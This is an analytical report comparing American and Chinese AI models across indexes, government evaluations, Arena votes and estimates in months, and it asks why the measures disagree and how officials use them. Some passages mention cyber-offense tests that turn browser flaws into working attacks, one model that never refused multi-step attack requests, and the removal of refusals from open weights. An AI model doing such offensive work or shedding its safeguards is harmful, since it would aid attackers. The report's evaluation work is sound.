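Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines fixed tests into one index. When it replaced much of the index's content in October 2026, the gap between American and Chinese models widened. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 3 points behind the overall leader in the old version and 12 points behind in the new one, where it scored 46 to 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

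The new version gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, which it measures with nine tests. One test has 132 tasks in real open-source software projects, and a model gets credit only if a project's maintainer would accept its change. Another has 70 scientific research tasks, and a model passes a task only if its work passes every check. About 60% of the index now uses private questions or private answers, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test, deliberately or by accident.

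The gap was widest on a set of very hard academic questions, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and the leader 68%, and on the research tasks, where it scored 34% against 63%. But it had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer's command line and makes up 10% of the index.

By early December the gap had grown to 18 points. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), 祁 (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, still the best Chinese model, 47. Most of the growth since October came from a stronger American model taking the lead. 祁, who runs an AI company, notes that Kimi ranked fourth under the old version and 12th under the new one. He thinks the change was reasonable, because complex coding and long independent work now matter more than answering knowledge questions.

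The choice of tests and the amount of computing both add uncertainty to such an index. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its highest effort setting and 35 on its lowest, which cost about a tenth as much per task. The American model could therefore be 12 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro or 11 points behind it, depending on the setting.

### Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, also publishes the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that it fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily reported a gap of about 3%.

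Neither article explains how Bloomberg Intelligence calculates the figure. ChinaTechNews mentions that two Chinese models had entered the top of the ranking on LiveBench, a test with checkable answers. If the percentage compares average test scores, it is sounder than Stanford HAI's, because a score of zero would mean that a model answered no questions correctly. Scores of 75 and 80 would give a gap of 6% whatever units the scores were in.

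Even then, the percentage would depend on the questions, and an index full of questions that strong models find easy will show them close together. Suppose two models get 75 and 80 answers right out of 100. Adding 100 easy questions that both answer correctly would raise the totals to 175 and 180 and shrink the gap from 6% to less than 3%.

According to China Daily, the gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence narrowed to 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. But in late October, an updated version of that model scored 32 on the new Artificial Analysis index, 26 points behind the leader and below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5.

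China Daily's article includes both the 3% and Stanford HAI's 2.7%. The figures are close by coincidence, since the 2.7% depends on where Arena's scale starts, but a reader could easily think they confirm each other.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models for capability as well as censorship. According to its first report on DeepSeek, America's AI Action Plan, which President Trump issued, directs the center to evaluate leading Chinese models and assess the state of international competition.

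CAISI uses almost the same mathematics as Arena, with tasks in place of rival models. Each model has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference:

P(model solves task) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(ability − difficulty) / 400))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit a large table of successes and failures. Only differences between scores are meaningful here too, so CAISI reports results in points or in months behind the American frontier rather than as percentages. It gives equal weight to each field it tests.

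In spring 2026, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. On a task that GPT-5.5 would solve half the time, DeepSeek would succeed about 7% of the time. The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested that its model matched American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI concluded that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

Much of the disagreement comes from tests that are now too easy. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results for Chinese models and GPT-5.5, some of which are shown below as percentages.

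| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 100 | 97 | 99 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 96 | 90 | 91 |
| Fixing public software projects (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 74 | 75 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 78 | 44 | 42 |
| Breaking into practice systems (CTF Archive Diamond) | 71 | 32 | 39 |

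The three models score nearly the same on the mathematics because all of them are close to full marks. On PortBench, which CAISI has not published, GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high as the two Chinese models. A report based on the top row could conclude that the gap had effectively closed, but the bottom two rows don't support that conclusion. CAISI says it chose its tests for the DeepSeek evaluation before seeing the results, which guards against picking the rows that favor American models.

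Z.ai said GLM-5.2 fell roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

CAISI's comparison also has limits. CAISI tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do, and the public cannot use those versions. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so Z.ai's or DeepSeek's online service might perform differently. None of its tests covers writing, advice or conversation, which make up much of what people ask chatbots for.

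#### Kimi K3 on Arena and in a cyber test

Kimi K3 is the best case for comparing the two kinds of measure, because Arena ranked it and a government tested it in the same weeks. On 2 August it was 24 points behind Arena's leader, so voters would have preferred its answer to the leader's about 47% of the time.

In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's ability to attack computer systems. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which a model gets a known flaw in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and must turn it into a working attack. The most capable American models gained full control of the target in 20 of them on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for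 the best American models.

The test was preliminary and covered a single field, so it does not measure the overall gap. But it is strong evidence that a model can nearly match the leader in a chat vote and still be far behind it on a task that experts consider important.

### Measuring the gap in months

A delay in months avoids the problem of the missing zero, and several organizations now give one. The figures cover different models and dates.

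The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an earlier estimate from the British institute. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* uses a Mozilla estimate in its headline. 祁 cites the research group Epoch AI, and China Daily quotes Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

| Estimate | What it covers | Months behind |
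|---|---|---|
| Zhang Yaqin | Chinese large models since DeepSeek's breakthrough | 2–3 |
| Mozilla | Chinese open-weight models | 4 |
| UK AISI | Open models of any country | 4–7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, average over several years | about 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 |
| Arena's text scores | Best Chinese model, November 2026 | 9 or more |

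The last row follows from the scores above. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and on 22 November it had 1503 points with a margin of 3, while Kimi K3 had 1488 with a margin of 4. No Chinese model had yet matched this nine-month-old American model, though Qwen3.8 Max had seemed close in August, before its score fell.

The ranking behind the phrase "effectively closed" gives the longest delay in the table because the top score on Arena's text leaderboard rises slowly. It rose by only 24 points between March and November, so a 39-point gap takes a long time to make up, even though it reflects only a small difference in votes.

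### Why the measures disagree

Arena's users mostly ask questions that any strong model answers well, which makes it hard to tell strong models apart. The same seems to be true of the French arena. CAISI's mathematics tests also have this weakness, with scores that cluster near 100% instead of 50%.

Voters also cannot check some of the work that separates the leading models. They can see which of two web pages looks better, and on the leaderboard for web pages the American lead is nearly twice as large as in chat. But they can rarely tell whether a long program will fail next month, and they cannot tell whether an attack on a browser works without running it. Agents often take hours over a task and produce work that needs expert review, whereas most votes on Arena follow a single short exchange.

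Presentation probably explains less of the small gap in the AI Index, because Stanford HAI used scores with style control, which removes much of the effect of length and formatting, though not of tone or flattery. Arena's treatment of ties has a clearer effect. In the mid-November table, leaving ties out widened the gap between the leader and Claude 3 Sonnet by about 43%. If the 39-point gap at the top widened by the same proportion, it would be about 56 points, and voters would prefer the higher-scoring model 58% of the time.

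#### Whether Arena overstates Chinese models

Arena's text scores place the best Chinese models much closer to the front than the tests from Artificial Analysis and CAISI do. Reading the 39 points as a measure of the models' ability in difficult technical work therefore overstates China's position.

But Arena also shrinks the differences among American models. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on Artificial Analysis's index in early December, yet on 22 November Arena's voters rated it exactly level with the nine-month-old Claude Opus 4.6. In CAISI's spring results, GPT-5.5 was 261 points ahead of Opus 4.6, but in early September Opus 4.6 was second on Arena and no OpenAI model was in the top ten. Voters being too generous to Chinese models would not explain why Arena orders the American models differently from the technical tests. The difference suggests that the chat leaderboard measures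 something else.

Rankings can give conflicting impressions of how a country is doing. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12th on Artificial Analysis's index in early December but 29th on Arena two weeks earlier. Part of the difference comes from how many versions of each model a list includes. For example, Anthropic alone held six of Arena's top ten places. A newspaper could use the same Arena table to report either that China was only 39 points behind or that it had no model in the top 20.

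The technical tests might underrate Chinese models for some users. China Daily quotes Yu Xiaohui, former head of a Chinese government research academy, as saying that Chinese models can have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks but are weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. Neither CAISI's suite nor Artificial Analysis's index lists a test of writing in Chinese. Yu may be right, but the evidence would have to come from votes by Chinese speakers, and Arena's Chinese-language voters may not represent the mainland public.

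### What officials do with the figures

In July 2026 the size of the gap between American and Chinese models was a policy question in Washington. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba seemed to have cut the American lead from months to weeks. The article discloses that Alibaba owns its publisher, the *South China Morning Post*. The day after the article appeared, CAISI and its British counterpart published their results for Kimi K3, and ChinaTechNews reported the 6% gap. An official following the news that week could have read that the American lead was a matter of weeks, that it was 6%, or that it was large.

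Chow lists three decisions that American officials face, each of which needs different evidence. The first, how tightly to control access to the best American models, depends on what those models can do that others cannot, such as turning a browser flaw into a working attack. Preference votes contain almost no information about such abilities.

Whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States depends on the models people can download. In October, Artificial Analysis had Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 points behind the leader, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best Chinese models with released weights were 26 points behind. Safety also matters. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused when asked to develop attacks in a series of steps, and anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals. The Decoder reports that the British institute warned against complacency about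 the gap, because nobody can recall an open model once it is released.

Preference votes are more useful for the third question, how to persuade other countries to use American AI. Most people abroad will use a chatbot for ordinary questions, and if they cannot tell the best American model from a Chinese one, they may choose by price. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. China Daily reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model over 30 days on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models.

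CAISI relies on its own tests, and none of the government evaluations described here bases a conclusion on an Arena score. Arena is more likely to influence policy indirectly, through surveys such as the AI Index and the press coverage that follows. That influence is hard to trace, because an official who reads that the gap has closed could conclude that export controls on chips have failed, or that they need tightening, without mentioning Arena.

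Newspapers and governments also use the rankings to follow their own country's models. IT之家 adds a list of Chinese models below Arena's top ten each week, whatever their rank. In August, the Korean outlet Financial News treated the entry of Upstage's Solar Pro 4 on the agent leaderboard as a national first, although being the first Korean model on a list is weak evidence of its quality. France runs its own arena, where Mistral has come first.

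A government that pays for a national model may want a numerical target, but a percentage of the leader's Arena score would be a poor choice. In mid-November 2026, 90% of the top score was about 1373 points, and a model with that score would win only 29% of its battles against the leader. A target win rate against a named rival would be clearer. The government could also choose the voters, for example by asking speakers of the national language to write their own prompts.
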